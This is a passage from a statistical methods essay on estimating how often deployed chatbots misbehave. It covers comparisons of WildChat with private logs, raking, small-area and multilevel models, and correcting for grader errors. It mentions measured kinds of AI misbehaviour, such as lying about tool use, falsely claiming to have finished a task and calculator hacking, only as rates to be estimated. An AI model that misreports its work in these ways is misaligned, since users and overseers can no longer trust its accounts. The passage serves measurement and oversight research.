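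Williams and colleagues tested how well volunteered conversations can stand in for private logs. They ran deployment simulations of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 random WildChat conversations each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT's actual traffic. They describe no reweighting. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private logs. If an estimate of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate is about 4 or about 24 per 100,000.

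WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer's critics could use it to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to show reliably that a new model is safer than the last.

The companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covers five models, adding OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to the three in the paper. Across 19 kinds of misbehaviour, 95% of its WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the eight kinds that involve misalignment rather than forbidden content, the estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. Six of those eight, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, are closely tied to tool use and longer autonomous work, and their raw errors were about 37 times as large as those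 of all the other kinds.

The factors of 3.6 and 37 can't both be plain averages. An error factor is never below 1, so the six tool-related kinds must average at least 37, and the plain average for all eight would be at least 28. The 3.6 is presumably an average on a logarithmic scale, where a few very large errors count for much less. If so, WildChat's estimates were fairly close for most tool-related failures and very far off for a few.

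Perfect weights would probably reduce WildChat's average error from a factor of 2.44 to 1.75 at best. Recent private logs have nearly the right mix of conversations, and estimates from them were still off by a factor of 1.75. Some of the remaining error arises because deployment simulation doesn't reproduce the product exactly, which reweighting can't correct.

Researchers can correct for one sampling difference without outside totals. Williams and colleagues drew their private sample by picking user messages at random, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. From WildChat they picked conversations at random and regenerated only the last reply, so a conversation with 30 messages counted as much as one with a single message. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Weighting each conversation by its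 number of user messages would bring the two samples closer, although the WildChat sample would still test only final replies.

### Totals that WildChat could match

A researcher can rake only on characteristics that appear in both the volunteered set and the published totals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is the fullest source of totals for ChatGPT and covers July 2024 to September 2026. It breaks down messages by topic, by whether they relate to work, and by whether the user is asking, requesting a task or expressing something. It also covers users' ages and whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. The first release used 100,000 messages a month.

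Many characteristics are available for only the volunteered conversations or only the known totals. WildChat's users had no accounts, so their ages, names and subscription plans are unknown. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that WildChat includes locations and request headers. The headers should usually reveal the type of device. But the first Signals release had no table by device or language, and it ranked countries by messages per person without giving their shares of the traffic.

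That leaves topic, work use and intent. OpenAI published the instructions its classifiers use, so anyone can label WildChat the same way. The release also breaks down both topic and intent by work and non-work messages. A researcher could therefore rake to two cross-tabulations, topic by work and intent by work, and rely less on how these characteristics happen to combine in WildChat.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that public datasets skew towards casual use. Raking on topic and work use could correct this. If a model claims to have finished a task more often when the task is a work document, an unweighted sample with too much casual use will underestimate the overall rate of such claims, and weighting by work use would raise the estimate.

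However, a volunteered sample can match a known total and still differ seriously from real use. About 46% of WildChat's conversations are in English. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use another language, though this figure counts users, not conversations. If English also makes up about 46% of ChatGPT's conversations, raking on English versus other languages would barely change the weights. But the most common other languages on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, while more than a quarter of WildChat's users were in Russia or China. If a model's safeguards work better in Spanish than in Russian, the weighted sample will have the right share of non-English conversations but the wrong failure rate for them.

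The cells can also contain many near-copies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large groups of automated requests in WildChat that share a template, and kept at most five from any group with the same opening. A later version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped everything from September 2024 onwards because automated use caused huge spikes in traffic. A researcher learns little more from a thousand copies of one translation request than from a single copy, but Kish's formula counts them as a thousand separate conversations. Removing the copies before raking is safer than relying on the weights to reduce their influence.

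Even perfect raking would not make it possible to estimate some quantities from a set with almost no repeated use, such as the share of users who encounter harm over a month. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of users in the larger version of WildChat had only one conversation.

The totals must also describe the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 users of AI assistants and raked their answers to match estimates for AI users. Matching all adults would have given too much weight to groups that rarely use AI. Signals covers individual ChatGPT accounts but not company accounts or Codex. The real misbehaviour rates in the WildChat test cover only the narrower frame that Williams and colleagues used. Raking to Signals could therefore bring WildChat closer to general ChatGPT use and still move its estimates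 away from those rates.

A harm rate for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would need totals for Claude, which Anthropic publishes in its Economic Index reports. The September 2025 report compared each country's usage with its population, with results ranging from 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore to 0.27 times in India. Multiplying these ratios by population gives rough country totals, which can't be calculated from OpenAI's ranks. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations in chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Anthropic mostly counts conversations while OpenAI counts messages, and their categories differ, so nobody can simply merge their totals into one set for all AI use.

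### Cells that no weight can fill

Weighting cannot make up for a type of conversation that is missing from the sample, because an empty cell contributes zero whatever its weight. WildChat fails the overlap condition because its conversations are short and mostly contain no long tasks that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude sessions increasingly consist of such tasks, and that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI".

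A researcher can merge an empty cell with a similar one, but this assumes that both have the same failure rate. Suppose 5% of use is chat about code, with 20 failures per 100,000, and 10% is autonomous coding, with 500 per 100,000. Together they add 51 per 100,000 to the overall harm rate. If the volunteered set contains only the chats, the merged cell would have a 15% share and a rate of 20 per 100,000, so it would add only 3. The weights would match the published total for coding exactly, but the estimate for that part of the traffic would be one-seventeenth of the true value.

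Matching on the type of output has the same weakness. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A person who checks each draft has more chances to catch an invented fact than someone who types one request and may see only the final text.

Nearly empty cells cause a different problem. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), 7.8% of ChatGPT messages involve creating, analysing or finding images and other media. If only 100 of 100,000 WildChat conversations fell in that cell, each would get a weight of 78, and the effective sample size of the whole set would drop to about 14,400. One harmful conversation in the cell would add 78 per 100,000 to the estimated harm rate. The conversations in the cell may also be unrepresentative.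 Some of WildChat's automated templates deal with image generation, so they could be used to represent people who ask ChatGPT to edit a family photo.

### Attempts so far

No published study appears to have raked volunteered conversations to usage totals and then checked the resulting harm rate against real traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) did the first part of this by labelling Australian WildChat conversations with OpenAI's classifier instructions and comparing the results with Signals. It treated the comparison as purely descriptive because the two sources differ in period, users and procedures.

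Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) applied post-stratification to an AI benchmark in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They had language models rewrite test questions in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people, then discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. Because this could leave some of the imaginary people with too many easy questions, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and weighted the remaining ones to match the original mix. Their totals came from the benchmark itself, so the weighted score describes the benchmark, not anyone's actual use.

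OpenAI could test raking with data it already has by labelling the 100,000 WildChat conversations by topic, work use and intent, raking them to match its private sample on those characteristics, and seeing how far the average error falls below 2.44. Outsiders could attempt a rougher version, because Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4's real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But they would have to write their own grading instructions from one-line descriptions, and the difference between their graders and OpenAI's could easily exceed any improvement from raking.

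## Harm rates for small groups of users

Even an accurate overall harm rate may not reveal that a small group of users is at much greater risk. Suppose one language makes up 1% of the invented week's conversations and has a harm rate of 388 per 100,000, ten times the overall rate. The rate for everyone else is then 35.3, so this language raises the overall rate only slightly, to 38.8. If a new model doubled the rate for that language, the overall rate would rise to 42.7, a smaller change than the standard error of a random sample of 100,000 conversations. The same arithmetic applies to minors and to people in crisis.

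The group's sample is usually too small to estimate its harm rate precisely. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 conversations in that language, about four of them harmful, and a typical 95% interval would run from about 3 to 770 per 100,000. Small samples also produce false alarms. If the developer divided the traffic into 100 equal groups that all had the overall rate, the chance that at least one group had three or more harmful conversations in its sample of 1,000 would be about 50%. That group's raw rate would be at least 300 per 100,000, nearly as high as the rate in the group that is actually at higher risk.

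Models behave differently across languages, though not in a simple pattern. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgments on identical prompts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If that figure requires all 12 languages to match, any two of them may agree much more often. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, although researchers have generally expected safeguards to be weaker in those languages.

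### Combining a group's data with a prediction

Small-area estimation handles small groups by combining each group's own data with a model fitted to all groups. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced its best-known model in 1979 to estimate income in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. Their estimates had smaller errors on average than either the places' own samples or the county averages. The US Census Bureau adopted the method, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts.

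For group $g$, let $r_g$ be the true harm rate and $\hat{r}_g$ the direct estimate, which uses only the group's own sample and has sampling variance $V_g$. Let $\mu_g$ be the rate that a regression predicts from the group's characteristics, such as its mix of topics. The Fay–Herriot model is

$$\hat{r}_g = r_g + e_g, \quad e_g \sim N(0, V_g)$$

$$r_g = \mu_g + v_g, \quad v_g \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

where $N$ stands for a normal distribution, or bell curve. The first line describes sampling error. The second describes how far groups really differ from their predictions, typically by about $\tau$. The best estimate under this model is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the prediction:

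$$\tilde{r}_g = \lambda_g\, \hat{r}_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\mu_g, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_g}$$

Suppose graders find 3 harmful conversations among 400 from one group. The direct estimate is 0.75%, with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. If the regression predicts 0.2% and groups differ from their predictions by about 0.3 points, the weight on the direct estimate is

$$\lambda_g = \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.43^2} \approx 0.33$$

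and the combined rate is $0.33 \times 0.75\% + 0.67 \times 0.2\%$, or about 0.38%. Statisticians call this pull towards the prediction shrinkage. It weakens as the sample grows. With 30 harmful conversations among 4,000, the direct estimate is still 0.75%, but its weight is 0.83 and the combined rate is 0.66%. At the other extreme, a group with no sampled conversations gets a weight of zero, so its estimate is the prediction alone. *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022) describes this case for Peruvian districts without data.

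Nobody knows $\tau$ in advance, but the groups together provide an estimate of it. Fay and Herriot chose the value that satisfies

$$\sum_g \frac{(\hat{r}_g - \mu_g)^2}{V_g + \tau^2} = G - p$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $p$ the number of coefficients in the regression. If the direct estimates scatter around the predictions no more than sampling error alone would cause, the estimate of $\tau$ is zero and every group simply gets its prediction.

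### Too few cases for a bell curve

The normal distribution describes sampling error poorly when there are only three harmful cases. It gives a 95% interval of −0.10% to 0.86% around the combined estimate of 0.38%, but a harm rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a rare harm, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of harmful cases, so it can be poor even if a sample of 400 meets that threshold.

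A worse problem is that the usual formula calculates $V_g$ from those same few cases. When a group happens to have many cases, its variance is large, so the model gives that group's data the least weight. If a group has no cases, the formula gives a variance of zero and the model treats the group's rate of zero as exact.

A binomial model avoids this by working with the counts directly. If $y_g$ of the $n_g$ sampled conversations are harmful, then

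$$y_g \sim \text{Binomial}(n_g, r_g), \qquad r_g \sim \text{Beta}\big(c\mu_g,\; c(1-\mu_g)\big)$$

The beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so it cannot produce a negative rate. The combined estimate is

$$\tilde{r}_g = \frac{c\,\mu_g + y_g}{c + n_g}$$

The prediction therefore counts as much as $c$ extra conversations. A typical difference of 0.3 points around a prediction of 0.2% corresponds to a $c$ of about 221. For samples of 400, the two models give very different results:

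| Harmful cases in 400 | Direct estimate | Fay–Herriot | Binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.38% | 0.55% |
| 6 | 1.50% | 0.45% | 1.04% |

The binomial model gives the direct estimate a weight of 0.64 in every row. For three cases, its 95% interval runs from about 0.13% to 1.3%.

Developers who prefer the Fay–Herriot model can correct much of the error by smoothing the variances across groups. Calculating $V_g$ from the predicted rate of 0.2% also gives 0.55% for three cases. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on hospital data in which intervals based on pooled variances contained the true value about as often as they should, while those based on each group's own variance missed it too often.

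The choice of $c$ also matters. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula to predict success rates on AI benchmarks, but fixes $c$ at two so that new data quickly replace the prediction. For the group with three cases, that setting would leave the estimate at 0.75%.

### Estimating a language-by-topic-by-age table

Groups often overlap. Some Swahili speakers are minors, for example. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) handles this by estimating a rate for every small cell and then adding up the cells that make up each group. Gelman and Little introduced it in 1997 in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*. Dividing conversations by 20 languages, ten topics and four age bands gives 800 cells. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from the invented week would contain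 about 39 harmful ones, so at least 760 cells would have none.

The first step is to fit a regression to all the sampled conversations. For cell $c$,

$$\ln\frac{r_c}{1-r_c} = \alpha + a_{\text{language}} + b_{\text{topic}} + d_{\text{age}}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of harm, so each effect multiplies the odds. For a rare harm, this is nearly the same as multiplying the rate. The model treats the 20 language effects as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. Topic effects and age-band effects each have their own distribution. A language with little data therefore gets an effect close to the average unless its data strongly indicate otherwise.

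The second step is to predict a rate for every cell, including cells with no sampled conversations. The third is post-stratification, which averages those rates, weighting each by its cell's share of the group's real traffic.

For example, suppose the fitted model covers only two kinds of topic and two age bands. It estimates a harm rate of 20 per 100,000 for adults' everyday conversations in English, and it multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5 for Swahili, by 20 for conversations about distress and by 2 for users under 18.

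| Swahili conversations | Predicted rate per 100,000 | Share of Swahili traffic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, everyday topics | 30 | 79% | 23.7 |
| Under 18, everyday topics | 60 | 19% | 11.4 |
| Adults, distress | 596 | 1% | 6.0 |
| Under 18, distress | 1,186 | 1% | 11.9 |

The estimate for Swahili is 53 per 100,000. Averaging only the two rows for minors gives 116 for Swahili speakers under 18.

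*Bounding MrP* (2026) points out that the last step needs the full joint table of traffic. With only the separate totals that raking uses, the estimate for Swahili could be anywhere from 47 to 59. The regression also assumes that the effects multiply. If Swahili-speaking minors in distress face a danger beyond the three separate effects, the estimate will leave it out unless the regression includes a term for that combination, and there may be too few cases to estimate that term.

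Political scientists can check MRP estimates against election results. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied MRP to national polls from 1988 and 1992 and compared the estimates with the results in each state. A developer has no equivalent record of a group's true harm rate, so to test its estimates it would have to grade a much larger sample from a few groups.

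### Making the groups add up

Estimates for separate groups may not agree with a trusted overall rate. A step called benchmarking, which has nothing to do with AI benchmarks, forces them to. In its simplest form, the developer multiplies every group's estimate by the same factor:

$$\tilde{r}_g^{\,*} = \tilde{r}_g \times \frac{\hat{R}}{\sum_h W_h\, \tilde{r}_h}$$

where $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of all traffic and $\hat{R}$ is the trusted rate. Suppose three groups with 90%, 9% and 1% of the traffic have estimates of 30, 60 and 380 per 100,000. They add up to 36.2, while the trusted rate is 38.8. Multiplying by 1.072 gives 32, 64 and 407.

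Benchmarking corrects a model whose estimates are too low for every group, but it cannot locate an error confined to one group. If the whole shortfall came from the smallest group, that group's true rate would be 640. The overall rate must also be precise enough, or benchmarking will spread that rate's sampling error to every group.

### Subgroup estimates in AI evaluation

AI researchers have tested several of these methods on outcomes other than harm. Herlihy and colleagues built a model that predicted hospital readmissions and measured its performance for 32 combinations of race, age and gender. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. One sample had 620 women over 80, but only six were Hispanic. Their regression includes a term for every group and penalises large coefficients, so estimates for groups with little data draw on data from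 similar groups. It was much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower. An earlier method, from *Model-based metrics* (2021), gave even narrower intervals in the same test, but those intervals missed the true value too often.

The study closest to chatbot traffic is *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026). It used 68,371 chatbot replies that 1,500 people had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. Direct estimates from a 10% sample had a typical error of 2.5 points. A Fay–Herriot model that also used an AI judge's scores and facts about each conversation reduced this to 1.5 points. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, the average interval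 shrank from 15 points to 7.

Most of the gain came from good predictors. In a second test, on one model's accuracy in 34 kinds of benchmark task, shrinking every group's estimate towards a common average barely helped. Adding data on how often earlier models had answered each question and how the tasks were grouped reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. A predictor can be useful for groups even if it is poor for individuals. The AI judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with people's individual ratings, but at 0.93 with the group averages.

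Other researchers use hierarchical models to analyse benchmark results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to fit a binomial model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Their overall estimate was halfway between the two, while a plain average over all questions would be about 78%. Neither figure is weighted by how common the tasks are in real use.

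*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested how hierarchical models perform when data is scarce. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a common resampling method. The paper also found that AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models. NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar observation in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which applied related methods to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

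No published study appears to have used a small-area model to estimate harm rates from usage logs. Pinterest's breakdowns by country and part of the app come closest, but they are direct estimates. For very rare violations, Dobi and colleagues label more pins or pool a week of data. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more valuable for rare outcomes. But their own groups had about 108 ratings each, all of them informative, whereas 108 conversations will usually include no harmful ones.

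### When shrinkage hides the group at risk

Shrinkage pulls a group's estimated harm rate towards the prediction whether the rate is truly high or only looks high because of an unlucky sample. Herlihy and colleagues found this effect in data on five commercial speech-recognition systems, which made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. Their method moved the estimated error rates for both groups towards the mean, and did so more when it treated each speaker, rather than each recording, as one observation.

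If a group's true rate is $r_g$, the bias is $(1-\lambda_g)(\mu_g - r_g)$. For example, with a true rate of 0.75%, a prediction $\mu_g$ of 0.2% and the binomial model's weight $\lambda_g$ of 0.64, the estimates will average 0.55%, about a quarter too low. They are still closer to the truth than the direct estimates, with a typical total error of 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.43. With 400 conversations, the direct estimate is more accurate only when the true rate is above about 1.5%, more than seven times the prediction.

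But overlooking a group with a high harm rate may be far worse than investigating a safe one. Suppose the developer investigates any group whose estimated rate is above 0.6%. With direct estimates, it would investigate 58% of groups whose true rate is 0.75% and 4.7% of groups whose true rate is 0.2%. Shrinkage in the binomial model lowers those figures to 35% and 0.9%, which prevents most of the false alarms but misses more of the high-rate groups.

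The developer can lower the threshold, or base the decision on the probability that a group's rate is too high. For the group with three cases, the true rate has about a 37% chance of exceeding 0.6% under the binomial model. That may well justify an investigation, even though the estimate is only 0.55%.

Medical research on subgroups shows that applying the overall result to a subgroup and estimating each subgroup separately can both mislead. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated a trial of a drug that did not work in one subgroup. Applying the overall effect to everyone gave that subgroup a 95% interval that contained the true effect only 15% of the time. Yet for the subgroup that looked worst in the data, the standard estimates had larger errors than every shrinkage method, because a subgroup often looks worst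 partly by chance. A model that allowed for a few large exceptions identified the worst subgroup slightly more often than a version with a normal distribution (65% against 62%).

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) notes that the standard Fay–Herriot small-area model uses a single variance, $\tau^2$, to control how strongly every group's estimate moves towards the centre. The paper develops a method that adapts the amount of borrowing across groups instead.

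Better predictors reduce the bias, because shrinking an estimate toward a correct prediction adds none. The amount of training data in a language seems to be a weak predictor, because many models were more vulnerable in English. The share of a group's conversations that a filter flags could be a better predictor if the filter works equally well in every language. Developers should also publish the direct estimate and sample size beside the combined estimate. Readers could then see that a combined rate of 0.55% came from three cases in 400 and a prediction of 0.2%.

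Oversampling the group is the most reliable remedy because it reduces the model's influence on the estimate. Increasing the group's sample from 400 to 4,000 conversations raises the binomial model's weight on the group's own data from 0.64 to 0.95. The extra conversations have to be sampled randomly from the group, not selected because of complaints or flags. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. Without weights to correct for this, adding more ratings did not remove the bias.

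### Identifying groups in private chats

To oversample a group, the developer has to identify its members before grading. Software can usually recognise the language of a conversation, but a user's age is much harder to determine. Account records may include it, though minors have reason to overstate theirs, and a classifier that guesses age from the text will make mistakes.

Suppose minors account for 5% of all conversations, and the harm rate is 200 per 100,000 conversations for minors and 30 per 100,000 for adults. A classifier correctly labels 80% of minors' conversations but mislabels 5% of adults' conversations as minors'. More than half of the conversations labelled as minors' would then come from adults. If the labelling errors are unrelated to harm, the measured rate for minors would be about 108 per 100,000, little more than half the true rate. A larger sample would not correct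 this error, and shrinking the estimate towards a lower prediction would increase it.

Labelling people can also harm them. Herlihy and colleagues warn that assigning people to sensitive groups is especially problematic when it relies on inference, and that it can put members of marginalised groups at risk. A list of users whom a classifier judged suicidal would be dangerous if it leaked. A developer could assign the labels inside a protected system and release only totals for each group, although noise added to protect privacy distorts the smallest totals most. It could also ask a random sample of users for their age, with their consent, and use the answers to measure how often a classifier misjudges age. That would work only if the minors who answered were similar to those who did not.

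## When the graders make mistakes

The calculations so far mostly treat the grader's labels as correct. Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate a real grader is. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

Suppose the developer runs a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity on all 100 million conversations of the invented week:

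| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38,800 | 34,920 | 3,880 |
| Harmless | 99,961,200 | 99,961 | 99,861,239 |
| All | 100,000,000 | 134,881 | 99,865,119 |

The measured harm rate is 135 per 100,000, about three and a half times the true rate of 38.8, and 74% of the flags are false. None of this error comes from sampling, because the grader read every conversation. If it had read a random sample of a million conversations, the standard error would have been 3.7 per 100,000, far smaller than the error of 96 per 100,000 from grading.

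Missed cases distort the measured rate much less than false flags do. A grader that misses a tenth of the harmful conversations lowers the rate by a tenth, however rare the harm is. False flags come from the harmless conversations, which are nearly all of the traffic, so they matter more as the harm gets rarer. Perfect sensitivity would only raise the measured rate from 135 to 139, while halving the false-positive rate would lower it to 85. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune Pinterest's labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

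A low measured rate limits how many false flags the grader can have raised, since they can't outnumber its total flags. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 for calculator hacking, which implies a specificity of at least 99.96% for that behaviour. But we can't tell from the rate alone whether all of the roughly 35 flags per 100,000 were right or only five.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

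Let $p$ be the measured rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Flags come either from harmful conversations or from harmless ones:

$$p = q_1 R + (1-q_0)(1-R)$$

Solving for the true harm rate $R$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$R = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the invented week this is $(0.001349 + 0.999 - 1)/(0.999 + 0.9 - 1)$, or 38.8 per 100,000.

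The numerator subtracts 100 expected false flags from a total of 135, so a small mistake about the 100 makes the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose the developer believes the specificity is 99.9%, but is off by one harmless conversation in 2,000. If the specificity is really 99.85%, the measured rate is 185 per 100,000 and the corrected rate is 94. If it is really 99.95%, the corrected rate is −17. The developer can tell that a negative rate is wrong, but 94 looks plausible.

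Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the corrected rate with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the machine grades $n$ conversations, and people label $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones to measure its error rates. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-R)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + R^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

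For a rare harm, the middle term dominates. With 10,000 harmless conversations labelled by hand, it alone gives a standard error of 35 per 100,000, nearly as large as the harm rate. Reducing that error to 10% of the harm rate takes about 820,000 hand labels. The developer would do better to drop the grader, because people could reach the same precision by labelling a plain random sample of 258,000 conversations.

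Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader beats the same number of hand labels. In the invented week, a grader with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 28 per 100,000 to meet their condition. The condition is hard to meet even for common outcomes. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

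Researchers usually replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any measured share below 3.2% became zero after correction. With only 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

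The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With $p = 0$ the numerator is $q_0 - 1$, which is never positive, so no value of the sensitivity can recover those 23 cases. To find such cases, someone has to read conversations that the grader passed.

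### Measuring specificity on the wrong conversations

Developers often test a grader on a set with about as many harmful conversations as harmless ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction works with any mix, provided the grader's error rates on harmful and on harmless conversations are each the same in the test set as in traffic. For a rare harm, though, a balanced set is inefficient. Under the variance formula, the best mix for the invented week is about 270 harmless conversations for every harmful one. By the rule of three, even if a grader makes no false flags on 500 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 false flags per 100,000 harmless conversations.

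The bigger danger is that the harmless conversations in the test set are not typical. Test builders often include near misses, which are harmless conversations that look harmful, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations in the sensitive and flagged strata and 0.06% of those in the ordinary stratum, for a false-positive rate of about 0.1% across all traffic. If the test set contained only near misses, the estimated false-positive rate would be 2%, and the corrected harm rate would be far below zero. With only ordinary chats, the estimate would be 0.06%, and the corrected harm rate would be 81 per 100,000, about twice the true rate.

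Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check a random subset of the daily sample that the model labels, using the same weights. They normally publish the uncorrected rate and apply the correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented week, that limit would be 13.5 false flags per 100,000 and the grader produces 100, so the correction would apply.

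A grader's error rates can also differ between the models under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident result in the wrong direction, as it did here. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model, along with the difference between the two values.

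A much smaller difference would matter for a rare harm. Suppose a new model is as safe as the old one but writes in a style that raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. Correcting its harm rate with the old error rates would give 61 per 100,000, an apparent increase of 57%.

Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model prevents this mistake but widens the interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two arms of an experiment while allowing for uncertainty about the grader. The interval ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so it was unclear which arm had the higher rate.

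### Correcting by the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. A machine grades everything, people label a random sample $s$ of $m$ conversations, and the developer adjusts the machine's rate by the average difference between the two sets of labels. If $g_i$ is 1 when the grader flags conversation $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when people label it harmful, the estimate is

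$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in s} (y_j - g_j)$$

In a random sample of 100,000 conversations from the invented week, people would find 38.8 harmful ones on average and the grader would flag 134.9. Adding the average difference of −96.1 per 100,000 to the grader's 134.9 gives 38.8.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that three conditions hold. The hand-labelled conversations must be a random sample of the traffic, or have known inclusion probabilities that the developer uses to weight the differences. The same grader, with the same instructions, must label both the sample and the traffic. Nobody may have tuned the grader on the sampled labels. A balanced test set does not meet the first condition. People would label 50% of it harmful and the grader would flag 45.05%, so the correction would wrongly add almost five percentage points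 and give a harm rate of 5.1%.

Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference therefore fail in different circumstances. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of harmful cases differs between the labelled set and the traffic. But a developer with access to its own logs can draw the random sample that prediction-powered inference needs, and it can't guarantee that a grader's error rates will carry over to the traffic, as Rogan–Gladen assumes.

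Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator. Auditors who have a book value for every item in a warehouse recount a random few and use the average discrepancy to correct the total. If even machine grading is too expensive for all the traffic, the developer can grade a large random sample by machine and have people label part of it. This is two-phase sampling, which Neyman described in 1938. It adds the sampling error of the first, larger sample.

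Being unbiased doesn't make the estimate precise. The table compares several ways to use 100,000 hand labels in the invented week when the machine has graded every conversation:

| Method | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Hand labels from a random sample, no grader | 6.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from those labels | 11.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 5.5 |
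| Strata of flagged and unflagged conversations, labels in proportion to size | 5.5 |
| The same strata, Neyman allocation | 2.2 |

The plain version of prediction-powered inference does worse than ignoring the grader, because every false flag in the hand-labelled sample adds noise to the average difference. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's labels by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat{R} = \bar{y}_s + \lambda\,(\bar{g} - \bar{g}_s)$$

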